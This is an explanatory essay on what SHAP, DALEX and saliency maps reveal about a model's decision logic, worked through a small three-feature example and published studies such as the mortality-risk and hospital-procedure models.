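# What SHAP, DALEX and saliency maps show of a model's decision logic

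## What would it mean to explain a whole model?

SHAP, DALEX and saliency maps help explain the outputs of machine-learning models. SHAP divides one prediction among its inputs using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. DALEX is a software toolkit that collects several separate summaries of a model's behaviour. A saliency map is a heat map, usually laid over an image, that marks the parts to which a method attributes the prediction. Analysts often use all three to describe how a model decides in general. That is a larger claim than an explanation of one prediction, and how far the tools support it depends on what counts as explaining a model.

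### Models, predictions and attributions

A machine-learning model is a procedure for turning inputs into an output. Each input is called a feature, such as a person's age, the floor area of a house or the brightness of a pixel. The output is the model's prediction, such as a sale price or the probability that a photograph shows a dog. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the details of the procedure. It adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to reduce the error on a set of examples with known answers. The error is the gap between a prediction and the true value.

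A small error does not reveal a model's decision logic, which is how the model combines its features into an output, including which features change the effect of others. In the *Introduction* to his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar recalls a classifier that told wolves from dogs by relying on the snow in the background of the photographs. Its performance on the test data did not suffer, as one would expect if the test photographs had the same snow.

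Many explanations consist of attributions, numbers that assign each feature a share of a prediction (or, in some methods, of the model's error). In *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, Honegger (2018) gives the example of a house whose above-average size raised its predicted price by 50,000 and whose excellent location raised it by another 30,000. Such attributions measure differences from a baseline, which is either a reference input or an average output. If the average predicted price were 500,000, these two attributions would account for a prediction of 580,000. If the baseline were drawn only from houses in the same good neighbourhood, the attribution to location would shrink, perhaps to zero, even though neither the house nor the model had changed.

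Honegger's example is a local explanation, which covers one prediction. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset or all possible inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, link the two to different needs. A person whose loan application was rejected wants the reasons for that decision, whereas a scientist, or an auditor looking for bias, wants to know which patterns hold in general.

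### Glass boxes and explanations after the fact

Some models need no separate explanation, at least in principle. XAI Tutorials' *Terminology* calls a model glass-box if people can inspect it directly to see how it generates its predictions. Examples include a small decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, and an additive model, which adds up a separate term for each feature. Other models can be explained post hoc, by a separate method applied after training. SHAP, DALEX and saliency maps are all post-hoc. Molnar's chapter *Methods Overview* describes how many post-hoc methods work: they take a sample of data, alter it, run the model on the altered data and aggregate the results. These methods don't use the model's weights, but others do use the model's internals, as many saliency methods do with neural networks.

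Researchers disagree about whether a model that is transparent by design gives a truer explanation than one produced afterwards. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), who compare sixteen glass-box methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, hold that it does. They argue that a post-hoc explanation is an approximation and may not reflect how the model reached its decision, while a model that is transparent by design represents its own logic exactly. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that somebody still has to verify. They point to attention mechanisms, the internal weightings that some language-processing networks place on words, which several researchers had taken for explanations before others cast doubt on them.

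There is also a more practical difficulty. An exact record of a computation helps nobody who cannot take it in.

### Taking in a model at once, or part by part

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that the word "interpretable" covers several different properties. The strictest he calls simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once: given the input and the parameters, the person can step through every calculation in reasonable time and arrive at the output. Decomposability asks for something else, namely that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own. One node in a medical decision tree might simply pick out the patients whose blood pressure exceeds some value. (Lipton's remaining category, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model.)

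Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because a deep tree or a linear model with very many features can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also distinguishes a model's total size from the work needed for one prediction, which can be small even in a large tree. Billa and colleagues capped the depth of their ordinary decision trees at six levels to keep them simulatable. Following one case through such a tree takes at most six questions, but the whole tree can have 64 end points, which few people could keep in mind.

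Molnar draws a matching distinction in an earlier edition of his textbook, under the heading *Scope of Interpretability*. Global, holistic interpretability, for which he cites Lipton, means understanding the whole model at once, including which features are important and how they interact. Modular interpretability means understanding how parts of the model, such as one weight in a linear model or one split in a tree, influence predictions.

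Molnar argues that a holistic explanation is very hard to achieve in practice. A model with more than a handful of parameters probably does not fit into a person's short-term memory. He gives the example of a simple linear model with five features, whose prediction is a weighted sum. Geometrically, that sum is a hyperplane, a flat surface in the space of the features, and nobody can picture more than three dimensions. So people usually try to understand a model by looking at its parts.

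The example conflates picturing a model with calculating its output. Nobody can picture the hyperplane, but anyone with a pencil can do five multiplications and add up the results. Lipton's test requires only the calculation, so the five-feature model passes. The point about memory is the stronger half of the argument, and it applies to models much smaller than a modern neural network, where a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications. Molnar concedes slightly more in the later edition, reserving "entirely interpretable" for very sparse linear regressions and very short trees, "if at all".

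Going part by part has its own drawback. Even in a linear model, where no feature alters the effect of another, a reader can understand each weight only alongside the others. Molnar describes a linear model of house prices in which the number of rooms has a negative weight. This is plausible because the model also contains floor area, and between two flats of the same size, buyers may prefer the one with fewer, larger rooms. Lipton makes the same point about flu, where the association between vaccination and risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

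### The mixed model and three levels of question

A small artificial model makes these notions concrete. The mixed model has three yes/no features, A, B and C, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each is yes half the time, independently of the other two. The output is 4 if A is yes, plus 8 if B and C differ:

output = 4A + 8 × |B − C|

| | B and C are the same | B and C differ |
|---|---|---|
| **A = 0** | 0 | 8 |
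| **A = 1** | 4 | 12 |

Each cell covers two of the eight equally likely inputs, so the average output is 6. The model is simulatable in Lipton's sense and holistically interpretable in Molnar's. Its complete logic fits on one line, so anyone can compare a summary with the full rule and see what the summary leaves out.

Questions about a model's decision logic come at three levels.

- **Which features matter?** In the mixed model all three do, since for each of them there are inputs at which switching it changes the output.
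- **How does the output change with each feature?** Switching A from no to yes always adds 4. For B there is no single answer: switching it to yes adds 8 when C is no and takes away 8 when C is yes.
- **How do the features combine?** B and C form an interaction, a case in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, while A simply adds its own amount.

These levels differ in how much of the model's output they let a person work out. Someone who knows exactly how A, B and C combine can write down all eight outputs, but a ranking of the features by importance isn't enough to work out even one. Molnar's overview describes two broad families of global method, feature importance and feature effects, and places measures of interaction under effects. Treating interactions separately is useful because a chart of one feature's effect can be correct as an average and still leave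 out what the feature does in combination with others.

None of the three tools offers global explanation in Lipton's strict sense. The *Methods Overview* classes SHAP as a local method whose Shapley values can also be combined across the data into global summaries. DALEX's summaries of a whole model, like the global methods in Molnar's list, describe its average behaviour across a dataset. Lipton calls a saliency map a local explanation only, and warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Drawing a general conclusion requires looking at many maps together. People who call such results global explanations are using the phrase roughly as Doshi-Velez and Kim do, to mean knowledge of the patterns present in general. That knowledge can be useful, but it is much less than the ability to work out what the model will do.

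### A true explanation and a true picture

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that sounds right but does not reflect the model's reasoning, such as one shown to a judge alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also argue against labeling explanations simply as faithful or unfaithful, because any explanation is an approximation that loses information and will fail on some input. They ask instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still counts measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers have to rely on proxies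 that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary from one task or model to another.

The mental model a reader takes away is a separate matter. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. Researchers usually test it with forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim define as giving people an explanation and an input and asking them for the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Molnar's chapter *Interpretability* cites a definition of interpretability as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result.

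Hase and Bansal observe in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) that forward simulation becomes trivial if the explanation reveals the answer. This happens with LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction and displays the predicted probability. A stricter version of the test therefore asks people to predict the model's output on inputs they have not seen it handle. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) recommends forward simulation as a rigorous test of faithfulness that also captures much of how intelligible an explanation is. Good predictions are evidence of both, but poor predictions could mean either that the explanation was wrong or that the reader misunderstood it.

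Even a faithful explanation can mislead a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, study text classifiers built in two stages, where a selector picks out some words and a predictor receives only those. The highlighted words are a faithful explanation by construction, since nothing else reaches the predictor. But the selector could have already made the decision and passed it on as a code, for instance by highlighting the beginning of the text for one class and the end for another. A reader who assumed that the meaning of the words determined the decision would then be wrong. To test whether such a code was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to guess the decision from the pattern of highlighting, without the words. On film reviews, where random guessing scores 50 per cent, it reached 69 per cent for one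 system and 54 for another. On a different dataset, it did little better than chance for the first system. As Jacovi and Goldberg say, the experiment does not prove that the predictors used such a code, but it does show that faithfulness in the accepted sense does not rule one out.

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue that an explanation's success depends on both what it contains and what a person understands from it. It is easy to read too much into attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several misreadings found in published applied work, including the belief that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. Honegger's figure of 50,000 for the size of a house is relative to a baseline, so it does not give the value of an extra room.

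Suppose an explanation of the mixed model correctly reports that switching B to yes adds 8 for an input where C is no. A reader who expects the same increase when C is yes will be wrong by 16, because the switch then subtracts 8. Participants in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) made this kind of inference, applying a trend from one loan applicant to others because they assumed that the model responded to its features in the same way for everyone.

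## How does SHAP build a picture of the whole model?

SHAP builds its global summaries from its attributions for single predictions. Lundberg and Lee introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It is based on the Shapley value, a rule Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the model's features, and the payoff is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

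### Revealing the features one at a time

For someone who knows the model but cannot see the input, the best estimate of the output is the average output. The estimate changes as the features are revealed one by one, and it equals the prediction once all of them are known. SHAP assigns each feature the change that follows when it is revealed. Because that change can depend on which features were revealed earlier, SHAP averages it over every possible order.

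At A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, the mixed model, 4A + 8 × |B − C|, outputs 12. Its average output is 6, so SHAP divides the remaining 6 among the inputs. Learning A raises the estimate by 2, because the term 4A goes from its average of 2 to its actual value of 4. Learning B without C changes nothing, since C is still equally likely to match B or differ from it. Learning C after B raises the estimate by 4, because B and C are then known to differ.

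| Order | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2** | **2** | **2** |

So all three features have a SHAP value of 2. A contributes 2 in every order, while B and C each contribute 0 or 4 depending on the order, which averages to 2.

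In symbols, let v(S) be the expected output for someone who knows only the features in the set S, and let M be the number of features. The SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change that i makes on joining S. The first is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For B, the sets without C contribute nothing. The set {C} has a weight of 1/6 and the set {A, C} a weight of 1/3, and B adds 4 to each, which again makes 2.

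Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature, only this formula has local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the baseline and the attributions add up to the prediction, as 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12 does here. Missingness, as *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) defines it, means that a feature gets zero if adding it to a set S never changes v(S), whatever the set. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall.

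The Saabas method, an earlier method for decision trees, lacks consistency. It follows an input down the tree and gives each feature the change in average output at its own split, so it uses only the order in which the tree splits on the features. When Lundberg and colleagues tried it on trees that compute a logical AND, features near the top got much less credit than features near the bottom, even though every feature plays an equal part. They also found small trees in which making the model depend more on a feature lowered that feature's Saabas value.

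The uniqueness proof takes v(S) as given, but v(S) is not part of the model. Someone has to decide how to define the model's expected output when some of its features are unknown.

### Removing a feature

Most models cannot run on an input with gaps, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from data and averages the outputs. The two main ways to fill them are conditioning and independent replacement. Conditioning draws values that fit the known features. For example, if a person is 190 centimetres tall, it draws a weight from people of about that height, while independent replacement draws the weight from everyone. Researchers also call conditioning the conditional or observational approach, and independent replacement the marginal or interventional approach. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by conditioning but, because this is hard to compute, approximate it by replacement. The approximation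 is correct if the features are independent, as they are in the mixed model, so both methods give the same result there.

The choice between replacement and conditioning matters when one feature carries information about another. Suppose a model outputs 4A and never uses B, but B equals A in every row of the data. If A is 1 in half the rows and 0 in the rest, the average output is 2. At A = B = 1 the output is 4, so SHAP divides the difference of 2 between A and B. Under replacement, fixing B doesn't change the average output, so A gets 2 and B gets 0. Under conditioning, B = 1 implies A = 1, so whichever feature comes first gets the whole 2. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1.

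Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same example, without the factor of 4, to argue that conditioning is the wrong choice. B receives credit although no change to B could alter the output. The missingness property does not rule this out, because B does change v(S) under conditioning. They defend replacement on causal grounds, separating a person's real characteristics from the numbers fed into the program. However the characteristics influence one another in the world, an analyst can set one number and leave the rest alone. Replacement measures the effect of doing so on the output. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) goes further and rejects conditioning whenever features are correlated, arguing that it turns correlations in the data into effects that the model does not have.

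*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland, who were concerned with risk management, took the opposite view. Replacement runs the model on combinations of values that real data never contain, and it can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of SHAP that differ only in how they represent an absent feature. Some fix it at zero or at its mean, and others draw from inputs for which the model gives a particular kind of output. No version did best overall in automated tests on several risk datasets. Versions that concentrated the credit on a few features tended to find the features that restored the model's confidence fastest, but their attributions shifted more when the input changed slightly. In practice, conditioning and replacement are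 by far the most common ways to represent an absent feature, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022).

### The case against Shapley values

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two a catch-22. Conditioning requires a model of how the features relate to one another, in principle a separate distribution for every set of known features. It also makes the attributions depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose a model outputs 8 if A and B are both yes and 0 otherwise, where A and B are independent and each is yes half the time. The average output is 2, so when both are yes, A and B split the remaining 6 equally and get 3 each. If the analyst also lists a third feature, C, that always equals B, conditioning raises A's attribution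 to 3.33 and gives B and C 1.33 each, although the model's predictions are the same. If B were a sensitive characteristic and C a harmless-looking proxy for it, two fairness audits of the same model could report 3 and 1.33 for B, depending on whether the auditor had listed C.

One remedy, proposed by Frye and colleagues, is to average only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a redundant effect gets an attribution of zero. This requires knowledge of cause and effect, and Kumar and colleagues see a significant limitation in making the result depend on how much the analyst already knows.

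Replacement avoids these difficulties but runs the model on inputs unlike any in its training data. Kumar and colleagues consider a dataset in which one feature is the product of two others, as a room's area is its length times its width. Replacement would produce a room of three metres by four with an area of fifty square metres. The model's output for such a room is irrelevant to its decisions about real ones, yet it affects the attributions. This also makes deliberate deception possible. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but gave different outputs on the artificial ones that SHAP's sampling creates, so that the explanations looked fair.

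Another objection applies even when features are independent. Shapley's derivation relied on an additivity axiom, which says that the attributions for the sum of two games are the sums of the attributions for each. Kumar and colleagues argue that this axiom suits additive models but is a poor fit for others. Their example is a model that multiplies its features together, where each feature averages zero. Every feature then gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If the values are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. But adding one to the smaller value would raise the output to 11, while adding one to the larger would raise it only to 1.1. The split is equal because setting either feature to its average of zero would reduce the product to zero, but it doesn't show which change would affect the output more.

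People who want to act on an explanation face a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues describe a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0. A person at x = 1 scores 2, so the single feature has a SHAP value of +2. Someone who took this as advice to raise x further would lower their score, because 2 is already the maximum. Kumar and colleagues also doubt that the average is a natural point of comparison, since no input may produce it. The mixed model, for example, has an average output of 6 but can only output 0, 4, 8 or 12.

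*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) responds directly to the catch-22. It argues that the two kinds of removal answer different questions, and that the analyst should choose between them by purpose. Replacement gives attributions that are true to the model, and conditioning gives ones that are true to the data.

Their example for replacement is a bank customer who wants to know how to get a loan. They trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, to predict defaults on loans from the LendingClub website. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from replacement than when it came from conditioning. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because in a linear model the SHAP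 value under replacement is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the prediction falls when the feature is set to its average.

The example for conditioning comes from cancer research, where researchers use the model only to find out which genes matter. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a type of linear model that tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. Conditioning spread the credit across each group and recovered more of the 40 genes than replacement did. Chen and colleagues also fitted a linear model of five-year mortality on survey data from 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Conditioning still gave credit to body mass index because it correlates with features such as waist size. That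 would be a mistake in a description of the model's decision logic, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model uses proxies for a characteristic its developers excluded.

The reply answers the claim that both choices are unacceptable, but it does not address the multiplying model or the score that peaks at x = 1. It also gives anyone interested in decision logic a reason to prefer replacement, provided they check for strongly correlated features, because the model's behaviour on impossible inputs could then distort the results. Practitioners have not settled on one choice. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) describes conditioning as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, SHAP's algorithm for tree models, use replacement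 by default.

### Estimating the values

The number of sets S doubles with each extra feature. Ten features give 1,024 sets and 79 give about 6 × 10²³, so an exact calculation is infeasible for most models.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with the original method, works with any model because it needs only inputs and outputs. It draws a sample of sets, estimates v(S) for each by replacement, and fits a linear equation with one coefficient per feature. The equation has to be exact for the empty set and for the full set. In between, each set counts with a weight of

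(M − 1) / [ (number of sets of the same size) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

This weight is largest for very small and very large sets. With ten features, a set of one feature gets seventy times the weight of a set of five. Lundberg and Lee prove that if every set is included with these weights, the coefficients are the Shapley values.

The mixed model has six sets between empty and full, all with equal weight. The fitted equation is 6 plus 2 for each known feature. It is right for {A} and {B, C} but too high by 2 for the other four sets, because a sum of separate amounts can't reproduce the effect of two features that only work together. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression. With a term for B and C together, the equation would fit all eight sets exactly.

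Other recent work aims to get accurate values from fewer runs of the model. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, reports that drawing sets in pairs and correcting their weights matched the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP using 5 to 50 per cent of the sets. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) notes that simple random sampling uses each sample for only one feature. Its method first fits a flexible model to v(S), so that every sample can help estimate the values for all features. The remaining random error depends on how well that model fits. The same paper calls a variant named Leverage SHAP the state of the art, and *PolySHAP* explains that for KernelSHAP this variant amounts to giving every set size an equal chance of selection.

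Conditioning also requires an estimate of the expected output given each set of known features. Olsen and Christensen describe two ways to get one. The first draws artificial values for the missing features from an estimated distribution, and the second trains a regression model to predict the output from the known features alone. Training a separate regression for every set usually gives the best accuracy but takes a long time. Olsen and Christensen therefore used TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, which can make predictions for a new dataset without retraining. It was the most accurate method in most of their comparisons, and in the rest it came close in a fraction of the time. They only tested data with few enough features to go through every set, so the results do not show how well the method would work with hundreds of features.

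An estimate should also come with a margin of error. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that two current packages for conditional importances, shapr and xplainfi, provide no confidence intervals with proven coverage. An analyst who uses these packages to rank two features may not know whether the difference in importance is real.

Lundberg and colleagues developed TreeSHAP, a faster method for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. To find v(S) for one tree, the algorithm starts at the top and, when a split uses a known feature, follows the branch that the input would take. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by the number of training examples that went each way. TreeSHAP does this for all the sets at once by tracking what proportion of the sets of each size passes through each branch.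 The number of steps grows with the number of trees, the number of end points per tree and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with each added feature. A model of 6,765 trees with at most four levels then needs about 1.7 million steps per prediction, up to a constant factor.

Lundberg and colleagues call the results exact, which is true in the sense that TreeSHAP uses no random sampling, but averaging at unknown splits only approximates conditioning. The averaging uses what the tree recorded during training, and Kumar and colleagues point out that a tree has no record of features it never uses. In the example with the copied feature, B would get a value of 0 from a tree that splits only on A, whereas true conditioning would give it 1. TreeSHAP also has a second mode that uses replacement with a chosen set of background examples. The 2019 paper describes the branch-averaging mode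 as the default, but recent releases default to replacement, so the same model can get different SHAP values from different versions of the software.

### From single predictions to the whole model

Speed matters for global explanation because it lets an analyst explain every row of a dataset. Lundberg and colleagues illustrate this with the 6,765-tree model of the risk of death. The data cover 79 features for 14,407 people who took part in a US health survey in the early 1970s and were followed until 1992. The model predicts the logarithm of the hazard (roughly the rate at which people die) relative to a reference level, so an attribution of 0.6 multiplies the hazard by about 1.8.

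The simplest summary is a bar chart of each feature's mean absolute SHAP value across all the people. Without the absolute value, positive and negative attributions would cancel. In the mixed model, A gets +2 when it is yes and −2 when it is no. B and C both get +2 when they differ and −2 when they are the same. The mean absolute value is therefore 2 for every feature, so the three bars have the same length, although B matters only in combination with C. In the mortality model, age has the longest bar, followed by sex.

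A small effect on everybody and a large effect on a few people can produce bars of the same length. The beeswarm plot shows the difference by giving each feature a row and each person a dot, positioned by the person's SHAP value and coloured by the feature's value. Dots that would overlap pile up. In the mortality model, blood protein had a short bar, but its row had a long tail to the right, made up of people whose high blood protein greatly raised their predicted risk. Several other medical measurements had similar tails, always on the side of greater risk. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that this is because there are many ways to die unusually early when a measurement is out of range, but few ways to live unusually long.

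The colours also show the direction of a feature's effect. Men's attributions for sex were about 0.6 higher than women's, equivalent to about seven years of age. The dots were spread out within each sex because the effect of sex on the prediction varied with other features. The mixed model is an extreme example of this. In A's row, all the yes dots would sit at +2 and all the no dots at −2. In B's row, both colours would appear at both ends.

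A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical. In the mortality model's plot for systolic blood pressure, risk started to climb between 120 and 140, in line with earlier medical findings. People with the same reading could have quite different SHAP values, ranging from 0.2 to 0.6 at a reading of 180. Lundberg and colleagues coloured the dots by age and found that it accounted for most of this spread. High blood pressure added more to the predicted risk of younger people than of older ones.

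Vertical spread in a SHAP dependence plot indicates that a feature interacts with something, and colouring the points by a second feature suggests what that might be. SHAP interaction values, which extend the Shapley value to pairs of features, are a way to check. They divide each prediction into a main effect for every feature and an interaction for every pair. A pair's interaction is the amount the two features contribute together beyond the sum of what each contributes alone, again averaged over sets of other features.

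At A = B = 1 and C = 0, the mixed model's 6 points above average divide into a main effect of 2 for A and an interaction of 4 between B and C. B and C have no main effects, and the method assigns half of the interaction to each, so each has a SHAP value of 2. A's SHAP value is also 2, so SHAP values alone don't distinguish A's independent contribution from B's share of a joint one, but the interaction values do. They cover only pairs, though, so a rule that needs three features at once would still appear as a set of pairwise amounts.

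In the mortality model, the interaction between age and sex showed that the extra risk for men changed over a lifetime and was greatest at about 60. The beeswarm plot had not made this clear, since being male raised the predicted risk at every age. Interaction values take more computing because TreeSHAP has to run twice for each feature, once with it present and once with it absent. For their kidney disease dataset, which had 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time for ordinary SHAP values and more than three years for interaction values.

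Researchers can also use SHAP values to group people. Clustering patients on their raw measurements is difficult because kilograms and years have no common scale, and many measurements have nothing to do with the outcome. SHAP values are all in the units of the prediction. When Lundberg and colleagues clustered the survey participants by SHAP values, they got groups of people with similar predicted risk for similar reasons.

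### Explaining errors instead of predictions

TreeSHAP can divide the model's error among the features, just as it divides the output. A negative attribution then means that using the feature reduced the error, and a positive one means that it increased the error. Because the error is not a simple sum over trees, Lundberg and colleagues use the replacement mode here, with 200 background examples. The method needs the true outcomes, so it only works on completed cases.

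Lundberg and colleagues used SHAP to attribute a model's error to its individual features. They tested this on a model that predicts how long a hospital procedure will take, using 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year of data from two hospitals and used the following three years to simulate deployment. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error because procedures in those two rooms were a small fraction of the total. But the error attributed to the room 6 feature moved clearly from negative to positive at the point of the swap.

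Here the investigators knew which of the 2,185 features to look at. The same plots also showed two problems that nobody had planted. Errors linked to general anaesthesia jumped for a while because a broken link in one hospital's records system had left a field blank. A feature marking a procedure for irregular heartbeat helped the model at first but later harmed it, after new equipment and staffing changes had altered how long the procedure took. These findings are better evidence than the planted swap that the method is useful in practice. But they concern faulty or changing data, which an analyst can discover without understanding how the model combines its features.

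### Does SHAP match human intuition?

Both original papers claim that SHAP agrees with how people assign credit. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to explain a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both and 0 if the patient had neither. They asked another 52 people to divide five dollars among three men who had answered five, four and no questions correctly. The group had earned a dollar for each question its best member answered correctly. The Shapley division gives the men three dollars, two dollars and nothing. In both settings, the most common human answer agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or with DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks.

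In the tree paper, Lundberg and colleagues showed 33 people four small models that computed a sickness score from fever and cough. A third symptom, headache, was present in every scenario but never affected the score. Participants divided the score among the three symptoms for three patients per model, making 12 cases in total. Methods based on Shapley values matched the participants' consensus in all 12, while the Saabas method differed in several.

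Most of these cases were easy. In four of them the patient had neither fever nor cough, so the score was zero and there was no credit to assign. In another four the patient had only a cough, so only the cough could receive credit. In the last four the patient had both symptoms, and an equal split was the obvious answer because fever and cough have the same effect in all four models. These cases can expose a method that favours one symptom because of its place in the tree, but they do not test features with unequal effects, correlated features or more than two features that matter.

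In both papers, the participants also knew the rule before they assigned credit. Their agreement with SHAP therefore means that it divides credit as people would if they already understood the model. Neither study tested whether people can come to understand an unfamiliar model from its SHAP values. A sensible division of credit also may not help with a practical decision. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues gave 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, explanations from their eight versions of SHAP. None of the versions made decisions more accurate than having no explanation, although the explanations made people more confident.

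## What do DALEX's model-level plots measure?

SHAP's global summaries combine attributions for single predictions. DALEX's main plots instead run the model on a whole dataset, in most cases after altering the data, and summarise the results directly. *DALEX* (Biecek, 2018) introduced the toolkit as a package for R, a programming language for statistics. An analyst first wraps a trained model together with a dataset and a function that returns the model's prediction for any row. The tools call only that function, so they need no access to the model's weights or structure and can put very different models on the same chart. *Model Interpretation*, by Dandl, Biecek and colleagues, describes comparison between models as the purpose of DALEX's design.

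*Landscape of R packages for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020) dates DALEX's first release to 28 February 2018. Baniecki, Kretowicz and colleagues wrote a Python version from scratch and first released it in April 2020 (*dalex*, 2020). Developers still maintain both packages. Version 2.5.4 for R came out on 15 July 2026 (Biecek, Maksymiuk and Baniecki, *DALEX*, 2026), and version 1.8.0 for Python on 20 January 2026 (PyPI, *dalex*). The changes in the Python release mostly keep the package compatible with newer versions of other software.

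Each tool answers a different question:

| Question | Tool | Function |
|---|---|---|
| How large are the model's errors, and where do they fall? | Residual diagnostics | model_performance, model_diagnostics |
| Which features does the model's accuracy depend on? | Permutation importance | model_parts |
| How does the average output change with a feature? | Partial dependence, accumulated local effects | model_profile |
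| Can a much simpler model imitate this one? | Surrogate tree | model_surrogate (Python) |
| How does one output change with a feature? | Ceteris-paribus curve | predict_profile |
| How does one prediction divide among the features? | Break-down plot, SHAP values | predict_parts |

### Residuals

A residual is the actual value minus the model's prediction. For row i, with features xᵢ and actual value yᵢ, it is

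rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ)

DALEX plots the whole distribution of the residuals, for example as a curve that shows the share of rows with an error larger than each given size. Analysts often reduce the residuals to one number instead, such as the root mean square error, √[(1/n) Σ rᵢ²].

Biecek compares a linear regression model with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Both predict an apartment's price per square metre from its floor area, number of rooms, floor, construction year and district. Their average loss is equal, but the forest has more small errors, and a tenth of its errors are larger than the linear model's largest. The forest therefore suits someone who mainly wants good typical predictions, but not someone who has to avoid large mistakes.

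Residuals measure a model's errors rather than how it computes its predictions, but a pattern in them can suggest that the model leaves something out. *Apartment-prices*, a set of notes on the same example, observes that the linear model's residuals form two clumps, at about −200 and 400, and suggests that the model may lack a yes/no feature. The plots of construction year suggest a likely candidate for that feature.

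### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when one feature's values are shuffled across the data. Leo Breiman devised it for random forests in 2001, and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici later extended it to any model. *Variable’s Importance*, a chapter from an online draft of DALEX's handbook, sets out the procedure:

1. Compute the model's loss L on the original data.
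2. Shuffle the column for feature j, leaving the other features and the true answers in place.
3. Run the same model, without retraining it, on the altered data and compute the new loss L*ⱼ.
4. Take the difference L*ⱼ − L, or the ratio L*ⱼ / L, as the importance of feature j.

Shuffling is random, so analysts usually repeat it and average the results. In the chapter's model of who survived the Titanic, averaging over ten shuffles reversed the order of two features that count accompanying relatives.

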